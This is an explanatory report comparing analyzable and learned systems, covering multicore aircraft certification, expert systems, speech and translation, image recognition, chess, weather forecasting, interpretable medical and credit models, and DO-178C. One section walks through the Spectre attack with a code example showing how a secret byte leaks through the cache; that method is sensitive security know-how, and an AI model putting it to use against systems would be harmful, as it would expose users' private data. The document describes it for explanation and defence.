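Predictable processors survived where simplicity had few drawbacks. Small controllers with fixed or nearly fixed instruction times sell in large numbers for cars and appliances. The Cell chip in Sony's PlayStation 3 also had eight processing units designed for predictable performance, with local memory in place of caches, although Sony chose a conventional processor for its next console. Researchers still design analyzable cores. *A Timing-Anomaly Free Dynamic Scheduling on Heterogeneous Systems* (2026) cites two of them, SIC and MINOTAuR. MINOTAuR keeps a form of speculative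 execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it knows whether the program needs them.

### How regulators accepted several cores

Aircraft makers came under pressure to adopt multicore chips as chipmakers moved away from single-core ones. Rapita Systems' *How to certify multicore processors* (2024) describes single-core processors as increasingly hard to buy. Rapita sells timing tools, so it stands to gain from the change, but regulators were also preparing for it.

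A group of aviation authorities published a position paper, CAST-32A, in 2016. Aviation Today's *EASA and FAA to Issue Further Guidance on Multicore Certification This Year* (2020) reports that the European regulator, EASA, also applied a standard set of conditions to individual multicore projects. General guidance followed in EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors (MCPs)* (2022) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s matching document, *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024).

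The FAA document sets out one acceptable route to *certification*, a regulator's approval based on evidence about how a company built and checked a system. It applies when at least two cores are active and any of the software, or the hardware containing the chip, is at level A, B or C. Level A is for failures that could be catastrophic, and the lowest level, E, is for failures with no effect on safety. For levels A and B, the applicant must do the following:

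- identify every *interference channel*, such as a shared cache or memory path, through which one program could delay or disturb another, and check that the chosen remedy works
- show that the programs' combined demands never exceed what the chip can supply
- show that every program works correctly and finishes in time when all the software is running
- detect and contain failures inside the chip, if necessary with a "safety net" outside it

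The timing evidence depends on how well the applicant has separated the programs. With *robust partitioning*, no program can use more than its share of time, memory or other resources, whatever the other cores do. Engineers may then work out each program's worst-case time separately. If they cannot prevent or limit the interference, they must determine that time by analysis and confirm it by testing the real chip with all the software running. The FAA prefers the real chip to a simulation because the interference occurs in proprietary mechanisms that a simulation may misrepresent.

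Applicants can skip the interference analysis for Level C software that does not need partitioning, but they then have to test all the programs together. The guidance does not cover *simultaneous multithreading*, in which one core runs several programs at once, because the FAA thinks industry and regulators have too little experience with it. It also does not cover systems that move programs between cores during operation. An applicant may still propose either feature but has to show separately that the system's behaviour stays predictable.

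These rules let aircraft makers use chips whose internal timing they cannot fully calculate. Where partitioning works, the applicant can analyze the chip well enough to bound each program's running time separately. Elsewhere, approval relies partly on tests. These may miss the worst combination of events, in which case the safety net offers some protection. In *Towards a multi-core certification Job-Aid for AMC 20-193*, Sharp, Standish and colleagues still describe multicore processors as a challenge for the most critical aerospace systems.

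### Spectre

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a group of attacks that use speculative execution to steal data. Consider this code, which checks that a position i lies inside a list before reading from it:

```
if (i < length)
    y = probe[4096 * data[i]]
```

An attacker first supplies valid values of i, which trains the processor to predict that the test will succeed. The attacker then supplies a value that points beyond the list, to a secret byte elsewhere in memory. While waiting for length to arrive, the processor acts on its prediction and reads the secret. If the secret is 42, the processor loads position 4096 × 42 of probe into the cache. When length arrives and the test fails, the processor discards y, but the loaded data stays in the cache. The attacker then times a read from each of the 256 possible positions and finds that the one for 42 is fast, which reveals the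 secret.

A processor's published instruction set describes how each instruction changes the registers and memory. Using that description, someone could correctly prove that the code is safe because it never reads beyond the list. The description leaves out discarded work and the contents of the cache, so analysis based on it could not reveal the leak. Major chipmakers had sold processors with speculative execution since the 1990s, and the attacks worked on Intel and AMD chips and on ARM designs.

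Software makers added instructions that stop speculation at dangerous points, but these instructions slow programs down. In 2019 Ross Mcilroy and colleagues at Google concluded that software alone could not fully protect secrets on vulnerable processors from other code in the same program. The Raspberry Pi computers on sale when researchers disclosed Spectre were not vulnerable, because their simpler processors did not speculate far enough to load the secret-dependent data.

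In 2021 Marco Guarnieri and colleagues proposed extending the instruction set with a contract that specifies what a processor may leak through speculation. Programmers could then prove that their code does not leak secrets on any chip that meets the contract, but someone would also have to show that the chip meets it.

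## Why did learned systems displace hand-written rules?

Chip designers work from a specification, the instruction set, but nobody has a comparable one for how a word sounds or how a cat looks in a photograph. For decades, AI researchers tried to write this knowledge down by hand, as rules, grammars and formulas that other people could read.

Learned systems, which extract patterns from examples, have since replaced most of these programs. Speech recognition, translation, image recognition and chess all switched before 2025, and current systems perform much better than the test results from those switches. Weather forecasting has only partly switched.

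### The XCON expert system

Digital Equipment Corporation let customers assemble their own VAX computers from about 400 components. Staff had to check each order for missing parts and decide where about 90 components would go. Several attempts to write a conventional program for this had failed, so John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built R1, later called XCON. It was an *expert system*, a program that applies if-then rules taken from human experts.

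McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981) translates one of the program's rules into English. Roughly, if the program is placing modules in a box, the current module connects terminals, and a suitable rack has enough free slots, then the program should check for panel space.

Each rule is easy to read, but how the rules act together is much harder to work out. On every cycle, the program compares all its rules with the facts about the order so far and applies one that matches. If two rules match and one uses all the other's facts and more, the program picks the more specific one. Suppose one rule puts any module in a free slot, and an engineer adds a second rule that checks panel space for terminal modules. The program now treats terminal modules differently, although nobody has changed the first rule.

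| Date | Rules | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Special cases added after experts corrected mistakes |
| June 1980 | 500 | Complete rewrite |
| December 1980 | 850 | New functions and missing knowledge added |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Seven years of regular use |

McDermott was surprised by how much the rewrite shrank the program. He concluded that adding rules bit by bit tends to make a rule base "convoluted" and harder for its maintainers to understand.

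Digital also had no independent definition of a correct configuration. The experts often could not state what they knew until they saw the program make a mistake. When six of them examined its output for 50 orders in late 1979, they found 12 mistakes, most in finer details than human staff normally worked out. Once the program was in regular use, staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders between May and December 1980. Wrong rules and missing rules were two of five roughly equal classes of problem, so the rules were at fault in roughly 16% of orders.

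XCON still became a commercial success. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon* gives its accuracy as 95–98% over 80,000 orders by 1986, with estimated savings of $25 million a year. But *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that about half of the 6,200 rules changed every year and that the program was becoming increasingly hard to change. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991) calls its maintenance a "nightmare" and attributes this to rules whose purpose nobody had properly specified.

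Digital responded by designing a better rule language, and no learned system replaced XCON. An engineer could trace, rule by rule, how XCON had configured a particular order, which nobody can do with a neural network. But as with an opaque design, Digital could find out how XCON would handle new kinds of orders only by trying them.

### Speech recognition

In 1971 ARPA, the US defence research agency, began a six-year project to build machines that could understand spoken sentences. Most teams relied on stored sound patterns and hand-written rules. One system, Dragon, used a *hidden Markov model*, which treats speech as a chain of hidden states, such as the sounds in a word. Each state produces the recorded signal with some probability, and the program estimates those probabilities from recordings.

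In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), Frederick Jelinek calls Dragon clearly the best system in the project and Harpy the best of those with hand-written rules, but he gives no figure for the gap. He was not a neutral judge, because he led the speech group at IBM, which used the same kind of model as Dragon. In a 1977 review, Dennis Klatt credited Harpy with meeting the project's targets. Hand-written rules therefore did not clearly lose this first contest.

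The advantage of statistics became apparent when IBM moved from artificial sentences to real ones. A recognizer with a hand-written grammar accepts only the sentences the grammar allows, so an engineer can work out in advance everything it could output. But people don't keep to the grammar when they speak. One of the linguists in Jelinek's group had promised to "just make a little grammar" for English but never produced one. Around 1978 the group began working on IBM's business letters, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words.

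The group chose the word string W that maximizes

P(A|W) × P(W)

where A is the recorded sound. P(A|W) is the probability that someone saying W would produce that sound, and P(W) is the probability that anyone would say W at all. "The ships sail at noon" and "the ships sale at noon" sound the same, so P(A|W) cannot separate them. P(W) can, because "ships sail" is much more common than "ships sale".

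To estimate P(W), the group counted how often each word followed the two before it in a large body of text. Many reasonable three-word sequences never appeared in the text, and a probability of zero would have made them impossible to recognize. The group therefore used a weighted average of the frequencies for three-word sequences, word pairs and single words. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and "the ship sank" never appears in the text. If "sank" follows "ship" 1% of the time and makes up one word in 10,000, its estimated probability after "the ship" is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.0001, or about 0.003.

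This method also let the recognizer keep an unlikely word under consideration in case later evidence favored it, which was impossible if a rule had already rejected the word. By 1984 IBM had a system that worked in nearly real time, although speakers had to pause between words and train it to their own voices.

People could look up any number in IBM's model, but they could not predict its mistakes by reading it, because a vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion three-word sequences. Neural networks then made the individual numbers impossible to interpret too. In 2011 Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft replaced the part of a speech recognizer that matches sounds with a deep neural network, which cut its word error rate on recorded telephone calls from 27.4% to 18.5%.

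StatsChat (2016), a blog about statistics, describes the first speech recognition system to do better than people on a standard set of recordings. The system had no information about nouns, verbs or grammar. Neural networks are now the usual way to recognize speech, and many convert sound directly to text, without the separate sound and language models that IBM used.

### Translation

A rule-based translator analyses the source sentence with one grammar, converts its structure, and builds the translation with another grammar. To turn "I miss you" into French, it needs a rule that swaps the subject and object, because the French "tu me manques" literally means "you are lacking to me". According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Voice Communication Between Humans and Machines* (1994), developers built all language-processing systems entirely by hand until about 1990.

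IBM's speech group began working on translation in 1987, using almost the same formula it had used for speech. To translate a French sentence F, its program looked for the English sentence E with the highest value of P(F|E) × P(E). The group estimated the probabilities from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. None of its members spoke French when they started, though some took a short course.

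The idea offended many linguists. Ney (2013) says most experts accepted Noam Chomsky's 1969 opinion that the probability of a sentence is "an entirely useless" notion. A reviewer wrote that "the crude force of computers is not science" when rejecting IBM's first paper on translation in 1988.

The early results were mixed. In US government tests in 1992 and 1993, judges found translations from IBM's statistical system more fluent but less faithful to the original than those from Systran, a long-established rule-based system. However, the statistical method was easier to extend to new pairs of languages because it needed only enough translated text, while a rule-based system needed new rules written by people who knew both languages.

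Researchers then moved from single words to phrases. A phrase-based system can learn that "prendre une décision" means "make a decision", although "prendre" on its own usually means "take". Google replaced Systran with its own statistical system in 2007 and began replacing that with a neural network in 2016. Google's researchers had people judge translations of simple, isolated sentences and reported that the network made 60% fewer errors on average than the phrase-based system.

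When a phrase-based system made a mistake, a developer could often find the faulty entry in its table of phrases and correct it, but a neural translator has no such table. General-purpose language models now also translate, although their developers did not build them only for translation.

### Image recognition

Before 2012, most image recognition systems had two stages. Researchers designed *features*, measurements meant to help identify what is in an image, and a program then learned from examples how to weigh them. In one popular method, which Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs published in 2005, the program measures how sharply the brightness changes at each point and in which direction. It counts the directions in each small patch of the image, then rescales the counts to allow for differences in contrast.

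One can prove useful things about features computed from the differences between neighbouring pixels. For example, making every pixel 10 units brighter doesn't change these differences, or the features, as long as no pixel reaches its maximum brightness. But nobody could prove that the features would separate cats from dogs, which was what users cared about, because there was no specification of either animal.

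In the 2012 ImageNet competition, programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network with about 60 million adjustable numbers, trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs. All five of its guesses were wrong for 15.3% of photographs, compared with 26.2% for the best entry that used hand-designed features. Within a few years, almost everyone in computer vision had switched to neural networks.

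The winning network kept one piece of human design, *convolution*, which applies the same small filter at every position in the image. If an object moves across the image, the filter's response moves with it, apart from effects at the edges. An engineer can derive this from the network's structure without knowing what any filter has learned to detect.

Even convolution proved unnecessary. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google trained a *vision transformer*, which cuts an image into patches and has to learn most of the relations between them. It did slightly worse than convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million images, but matched or beat them when trained on larger datasets of up to 300 million images. Both kinds are in use today.

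### Chess

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, then estimates how good the resulting positions are. Stockfish, a leading free program, used to make these estimates with a formula written by people. The formula added up terms for pieces, pawn structure, king safety and so on, and anyone could see how much each contributed.

In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a neural network that estimates a position's value from basic facts such as which piece stands where. *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a test of 60,000 fast games between the versions with and without the network. The neural version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a lead of about 93 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. A player with that lead is expected to score 63% of the available points, counting a draw as half a point. For a time Stockfish could use either method.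 The project's documentation, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, gives the final gap as about 250 Elo points, or an expected score of 81%. The developers deleted the hand-written formula in August 2023, and Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without it.

Stockfish still searches with a method called *alpha-beta*, which saves time by skipping moves that cannot affect the choice. Suppose the program has found that move A leaves it at least one pawn ahead whatever the opponent does. It then examines move B and finds a reply that leaves it two pawns behind. It can skip every other reply to B, because the opponent could choose this one, which makes B worse than A.

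Alpha-beta provably finds as good a move as a program that examines every line to the same depth. The proof makes no assumption about how the program estimates positions, so it remained valid when the network replaced the formula. It does not show that the estimates are right. Stockfish also skips some moves because they look bad, and the proof does not cover those shortcuts. AI systems that write mathematical proofs also pair a learned part with an exact one, but their exact part checks the final answer.

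### Weather forecasting

In weather forecasting, the analyzable design was a simulation rather than a set of rules. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves many national weather services, divides the atmosphere into a grid and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between its cells. Pinnington (2026), who works there, describes four stages: forecasters collect observations, combine them with an earlier forecast to estimate the current state of the atmosphere, run the physics model forwards, and prepare the results for users.

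The physics model's equations express known laws, such as conservation of energy, and engineers can calculate how closely the program follows them. But clouds are often smaller than a grid cell, so the model represents them with approximate formulas that researchers have adjusted to fit observations. Small errors in the starting state also grow until the forecast is useless. A meteorologist can trace why the model predicts rain on Tuesday, but nobody can prove that the prediction is correct.

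Learned weather models make forecasts without solving the physical equations. Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that during training, a model learns to turn the estimated state of the atmosphere at one time into the state at the next. To forecast several days ahead, it uses each prediction as the starting point for the next.

AI World's *The forecasting problem AI has solved, and the one it hasn't* (2026) reports that in 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the best physics-based system on 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day weather forecast in under a minute. ECMWF put a learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into regular service in February 2025. ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS outperformed physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures and used about 1,000 times less energy per forecast. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation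 met with positive feedback* (2026) reports that AIFS's errors are 5 to 15% lower than the physics model's for most variables in the medium range, which runs to about two weeks.

A forecast can have a lower average error without being better. Suppose 10 mm of rain will fall on either town A or town B, with equal probability. A forecast of 10 mm for A and none for B is right half the time and has a squared error of 10² + 10² = 200 the rest of the time, which averages 100. A forecast of 5 mm for each town always has a squared error of 5² + 5² = 50. A model trained to reduce this error will therefore predict 5 mm for both towns, even though it never rains in both. Lang and Magnusson write that the first learned models tended to produce maps that were too smooth.

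ECMWF dealt with this partly by producing many forecasts at once. Since July 2025 it has run a version of AIFS that makes 51 slightly different forecasts, so users can see the range of possible weather. According to ECMWF, this version beats the physics-based one on many measures, but its grid spacing is 31 km, compared with 9 km for the physics-based version. ECMWF also says the physics model "remains indispensable" for fine detail and for the links between the atmosphere and the rest of the Earth system.

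AIFS also depends on the physics model for its data. ECMWF trained AIFS largely on ERA5, a record of more than 50 years of weather that ECMWF built by combining old observations with its physics model. Each AIFS forecast starts from the physics-based system's estimate of the current atmosphere. ECMWF upgraded both models in May 2026, and its researchers are still looking for ways to combine them.

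This dependence may not last. Pinnington describes research at ECMWF on models that forecast directly from observations, with no physics model in between. If these models work well enough, forecasters will have less need to keep running the simulation, though they might still want it as an independent check.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that results like these follow a pattern. Over 70 years of AI research, he writes, "general methods that leverage computation" have proved the most effective by a large margin.

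Sutton argues that computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers plan as if they will always have the same amount. Building in knowledge of a problem helps at once and is satisfying. But if that knowledge only makes a program as good as a rival that uses ten times more computation, and the price of computation halves every two years, the rival can match it on the same budget in less than seven years. Sutton admits that a program could in principle use both knowledge and more computation. In practice, he thinks, the two compete for researchers' time, and built-in knowledge complicates programs in ways that keep them from benefiting from faster machines. He recommends search and learning because both keep improving as computation grows.

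The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that learned systems still needed a great deal of human ingenuity, and that Sutton overlooked it because people now applied it to designing the network, choosing how to train it, and collecting and labeling the examples. He also objected that only very large companies could afford to train the biggest networks, and that chips were no longer improving at their old rate. He wanted researchers to compare the total cost of each solution, including the human work and the energy.

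TechTalks' *The real “Bitter Lesson” of artificial intelligence* (2022) complains instead that Sutton cares about recreating a problem-solver from nothing rather than about solving problems. A company that needs its computers configured correctly this year may do better with hand-written rules, as Digital did.

Translation strongly supports Sutton, since a team that didn't speak French started a method that eventually displaced decades of work on grammars. It also supports Brooks, because the team relied on professional translators who had already put every parliamentary speech into the other language. Brooks's argument about labels is weaker now than in 2019. Large language models learn most of what they can do from unlabelled text, though people still choose the text and correct the models afterwards.

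Brooks thought it would be absurd to make an image network learn from scratch that objects can appear anywhere in the picture. The vision transformer learned most of this, and with enough data it performed at least as well as networks that had it built in, as Sutton would have predicted. Brooks was right that learning it would take much more data and computation.

Human knowledge mattered more in computer chess than Sutton's essay suggests. He cites IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, as a victory for massive search over human knowledge. Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions a second, but it evaluated them using some 8,000 hand-designed features. Stockfish's network also works partly because its inventors made use of the fact that a chess move changes only one or two pieces. The program can therefore update most of its previous calculation rather than repeat it.

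Weather forecasting is the hardest case for Sutton's claim that methods built on human knowledge eventually stop improving. Physics-based forecasts, which rely on a great deal of human knowledge, gained about one day of useful range per decade for some 40 years, largely because faster computers allowed finer grids. Learned models overtook them on most measures only after training on data that the physics simulations had produced. Some learned models also have human knowledge built in. AI World notes that Huawei's Pangu-Weather, another model from 2023, includes assumptions specific to positions on the Earth.

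Events have favoured Sutton over Brooks on the question of cost. Developers made up for slower progress in chips by buying far more of them. Universities cannot afford the largest training runs, as Brooks warned, but progress has continued. A learned model can also be cheap to run once trained, as ECMWF's energy figures show. The case for learning is weaker in some other fields. On tables of data such as loan records, for example, simple models often do nearly as well as complex ones.

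Sutton and Brooks argued about performance and effort, and neither asked whether anyone could predict what the finished system would do. Search is general in Sutton's sense and can still be analyzable. The human ingenuity that Brooks defends makes a system more analyzable only when it is built in as a fixed constraint. For instance, ECMWF's engineers limited the values AIFS can output so that it cannot predict negative rainfall. Anyone who reads that code can see that the limit will hold for any weather. If the engineers had only trained the model on records in which rainfall is never negative, they would have had to test whether it had learned this.

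A commenter on Brooks's post wrote that built-in knowledge should rule out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones, and that it is not at all obvious how to do this. Brooks gives the example of a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign. He suggests building in a stage that works out an object's true colour under different lighting, since stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. This stage would make the colour available to the network without forcing the network to use it.

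## Do interpretable statistical models have to be less accurate?

Learned features beat hand-designed ones by wide margins on photographs and speech, where a single pixel or sound sample means almost nothing on its own. Hospital records and loan applications have columns that are already meaningful, such as age and income. With such data, people can often choose an *interpretable model*, a statistical model simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches each prediction. Statisticians disagree about how much accuracy people lose by choosing one.

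### Pneumonia and the asthma rule

In the 1990s, American researchers trained several kinds of model on the records of past pneumonia patients to help doctors decide which new patients to admit to hospital and which to treat at home. One way to compare such models is by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who did badly than to one who did well. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

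Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recall in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that on one set of records a neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. Logistic regression, a standard method in medicine, multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. The team still chose logistic regression because they judged the neural network too risky to try on real patients.

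The reason was that another program, which learned if-then rules, had found in the records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. But a doctor who relied on the rule might send home the patients who most needed that care.

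The network had almost certainly also learned that asthma lowers risk. The researchers knew how to correct it for asthma, for example by retraining without asthma patients, but they could not tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women also received unusually intensive care, the network might recommend sending them home too. Logistic regression had learned the same pattern about asthma, but the researchers could see the negative weight and change it.

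Testing the models on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the rule held in those records too. The mistake was to specify models that predicted who would die after the usual treatment, when doctors needed to know who would die without it. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) explicitly stated their assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, but this does not hold for asthma patients.

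The comparison of 0.86 with 0.77 also exaggerates how much accuracy the team gave up. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), the source of those figures, covered severe complications and some intensive-care admissions as well as deaths. The best network scored 0.863 on 686 test patients and a set of 35 if-then rules scored 0.851, a difference that was not statistically significant. Logistic regression scored 0.774 when trained on 1,601 patients but 0.829 when trained on 800, so the researchers suspected that how they chose variables had hurt its performance. In the 1997 study, which predicted only deaths, the error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other.

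Small gains in accuracy can still be valuable. Cooper and colleagues estimated that following the network's advice would cut admissions from 59% of patients to 43% and save about $1.5 billion a year in American emergency departments. But they compared the network with doctors' actual decisions, not with the 35 rules, so the estimate does not show what the extra accuracy was worth. They also assumed that patients who did well in hospital would have done equally well at home.

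### One patient's risk, term by term

Caruana and colleagues went back to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients with an *additive model*, which has the form

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, and each f is a curve learned from the data that converts one measurement into points. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The most accurate version tested also had ten terms for pairs of measurements, such as age and cancer. The predicted probability of death is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

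For an 86-year-old woman with a temperature above 41.5 °C, the score starts at the baseline of −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. Her age adds 0.35 and her fever about 1.0. If her other terms cancel out, her score is −0.85 and her risk is 30%.

Now suppose she also has asthma and the asthma term is −0.3, a figure invented for this example. Her score drops to −1.15 and her risk to 24%. A doctor can see from the list of terms that asthma lowered the result. Setting the term to zero brings her risk back to 30%, and changing it to +0.3 raises it to 37%. Each change shifts every asthma patient's score by the same amount, so the doctor knows its effect before anyone uses the model.

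The model is therefore analyzable, but its predictions can still be wrong. The records contain too little data on untreated asthma patients to estimate the correct value, so the doctor has to rely on medical knowledge.

In the curves, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because those patients received earlier or more intensive care. The heart-rate curve had a strange shape because whoever compiled the database had recorded every normal heart rate as zero, which left no values between 40 and 120.

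The researchers gave up little or no accuracy to make their models interpretable. The table compares their models with random forests and boosted trees, two opaque methods that combine many decision trees. The second task was to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
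| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

In the 1990s, the neural network beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these pneumonia records, which would put the network roughly level with the additive model.

The readmission model stretches the meaning of "interpretable", because it has more than 4,000 terms. Usually fewer than 100 of them matter for any one patient, so a doctor can trace a single prediction. But a dangerous term could easily go unnoticed among thousands.

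### Why a simple model may exist

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it "a myth" that accuracy and interpretability must always conflict. Her claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful columns. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, she found that the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped her team find mistakes in the data, and correcting those mistakes improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did.

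Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 facts about each person. A program called CORELS found three rules that were about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years if the person

- is a man aged 18 to 20,
- is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
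- has more than three prior offences.

Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks get 1% of the entries wrong on a form with 130 entries, about 73% of the forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one error.

COMPAS is weak evidence against complex models, though, because experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks its formula would be interpretable if its owner published it. She cites more relevant evidence from studies in which standard machine-learning methods predicted rearrest no better than interpretable ones.

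She also gives a general reason to expect simple models to do well. Suppose the best model for a dataset is right 90% of the time, and consider every model that is right at least 89% of the time. Because the data are limited, this collection, which she calls the *Rashomon set*, may be very large and varied. If so, it probably includes a model that a person can understand. Rudin presents this as a conjecture, but the 1997 pneumonia study fits it well. One of its models had ten adjustable numbers and another had about 600. Cooper and colleagues calculated that they would need at least 27,000 patients to reliably distinguish any of the other models from logistic regression.

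Finding the simple model can be hard. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimizes

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so the program uses theorems to rule out most of them without testing them. It solved the Florida problem in under a minute. Someone also has to decide what counts as interpretable in each field. And a company cannot easily charge for three rules that anyone can copy.

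### Breiman's defence of prediction

Leo Breiman, who invented random forests, had argued the other side. In *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001), he complained that statisticians relied almost exclusively on models that assume a particular random process produced the data. He thought this had led to "irrelevant theory, questionable conclusions". He wanted them to rely more on algorithms that treat the process as unknown, which he considered more accurate and informative even on small datasets.

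Breiman had already used the name "Rashomon", after the film in which witnesses tell conflicting stories, as a warning. There are 142,506 ways to choose five variables out of 30. If several of the resulting models fit equally well, each may imply different causes of the disease, and a statistician who believes one of them may be wrong. The same caution applies to additive models. Caruana and colleagues note that their curves could change if someone added or removed a measurement and retrained the model. The curves show how the model works, which is enough to catch the asthma rule, but not necessarily how pneumonia works.

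On accuracy alone, recent benchmarks support Breiman. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models, including an additive model of the kind Caruana's team used, on 51 tables of real data. Among the opaque models, boosted trees did well, and neural networks matched or beat them after tuning and averaging. The best results on small tables came from *foundation models*, which are large, opaque networks that developers train in advance on many other tables.

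The lead of foundation models has since grown. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a network with 220 million parameters that takes a user's whole table as input and predicts the missing answers. The network ranks first on TabArena. Other neural networks still do best on very large tables and on new cases from a later period or an unfamiliar group, such as another hospital.

These rankings use Elo scores, as in chess, which depend on how often one model beats another, not by how much. A model that won by 0.001 on every table would still rank far ahead. Results for single tables are more useful to someone choosing a model, and *Robust Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) gives AUCs for many of them. On its breast cancer table, logistic regression scored 0.852, ahead of two kinds of boosted trees at 0.830 and 0.773 but behind a version of TabPFN at 0.886. On a table about wine, all seven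 models scored a perfect 1.000.

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that additive models are much less accurate when the answer depends on many measurements in combination. For example, if a machine fails whenever an odd number of its three switches are on, knowing the position of one or two switches leaves the chance of failure at one half. An additive model, even with terms for pairs, will therefore predict 50% every time, while a decision tree that checks all three switches is always right. Few real tabular datasets are this extreme, so additive models usually stay competitive.

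### Reasons for refusing credit

American law gives lenders a reason to care about more than accuracy. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its detailed rules, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific main reasons, and saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough.

A traditional credit scorecard is an additive model, so it supplies these reasons directly. Suppose a lender requires 110 points and an applicant scores 85:

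| Item | Applicant's points | Maximum | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past payments | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Card balances | 10 | 45 | 35 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| Recent applications | 25 | 30 | 5 |

The lender can truthfully name past payments and card balances.

Now suppose a more complex model deducts 40 points only when a short history and high balances occur together. Fixing either one would restore all 40 points. The lender could attribute 40 points to each factor or 20 to each, depending on its method, and nothing in the model determines which is right.

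The law requires lenders to give reasons but does not prescribe a kind of model. FedFin's *AI Adverse-Action Requirements* describes a ruling by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) that lenders using AI must still send adverse-action notices, even when another company supplies the model. A lender may therefore use an opaque model and add a second program to explain it. Rudin objects that an explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. The explanation may also name a factor the model never used, because that factor is correlated with one it did use.

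The duty to give reasons made opaque models harder to use and probably helped scorecards survive, but scorecards may also have lasted because they are nearly as accurate. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed just as well on the data, and one of them, an additive model, won a prize.

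The duty still stands in 2026. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on 21 July, does not change the notices. Its most important change removes liability for *disparate impact*, in which a neutral-looking policy harms a protected group without good justification. Lenders that feared such claims now have less reason to find out which variables in their models disadvantage particular groups. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework*, says it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the Act. Under another 2026 CFPB rule, lenders will no longer have to include their reasons for refusing small-business loans in the data they report to the regulator, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Substantially Scales Back Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*.

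## How were learned components admitted to aircraft and cars?

Aircraft makers have to justify their software before it carries a passenger, whereas lenders have to justify a model's decisions after it makes them. The rules for justifying aircraft software assume that people wrote it line by line. American car makers can sell a car without a regulator's prior approval, and learned components took over far more of the work in cars than in aircraft.

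### What DO-178C asks for

Regulators judge most aircraft software against DO-178C, a standard that the American organization RTCA published in 2011. It uses the same levels, A to E, as the rules for multicore processors. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) explains that the level sets how much evidence a developer must produce.

Developers have to link every requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. According to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, they must also show that everything the software does comes from a requirement and that no dead code remains.

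The developers then measure how much of the code their tests exercise. Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?* lists what each level demands:

| Level | Required test coverage |
|---|---|
| A | Every statement, every decision, and every condition within a decision |
| B | Every statement and every decision |
| C | Every statement |
| D and E | None |

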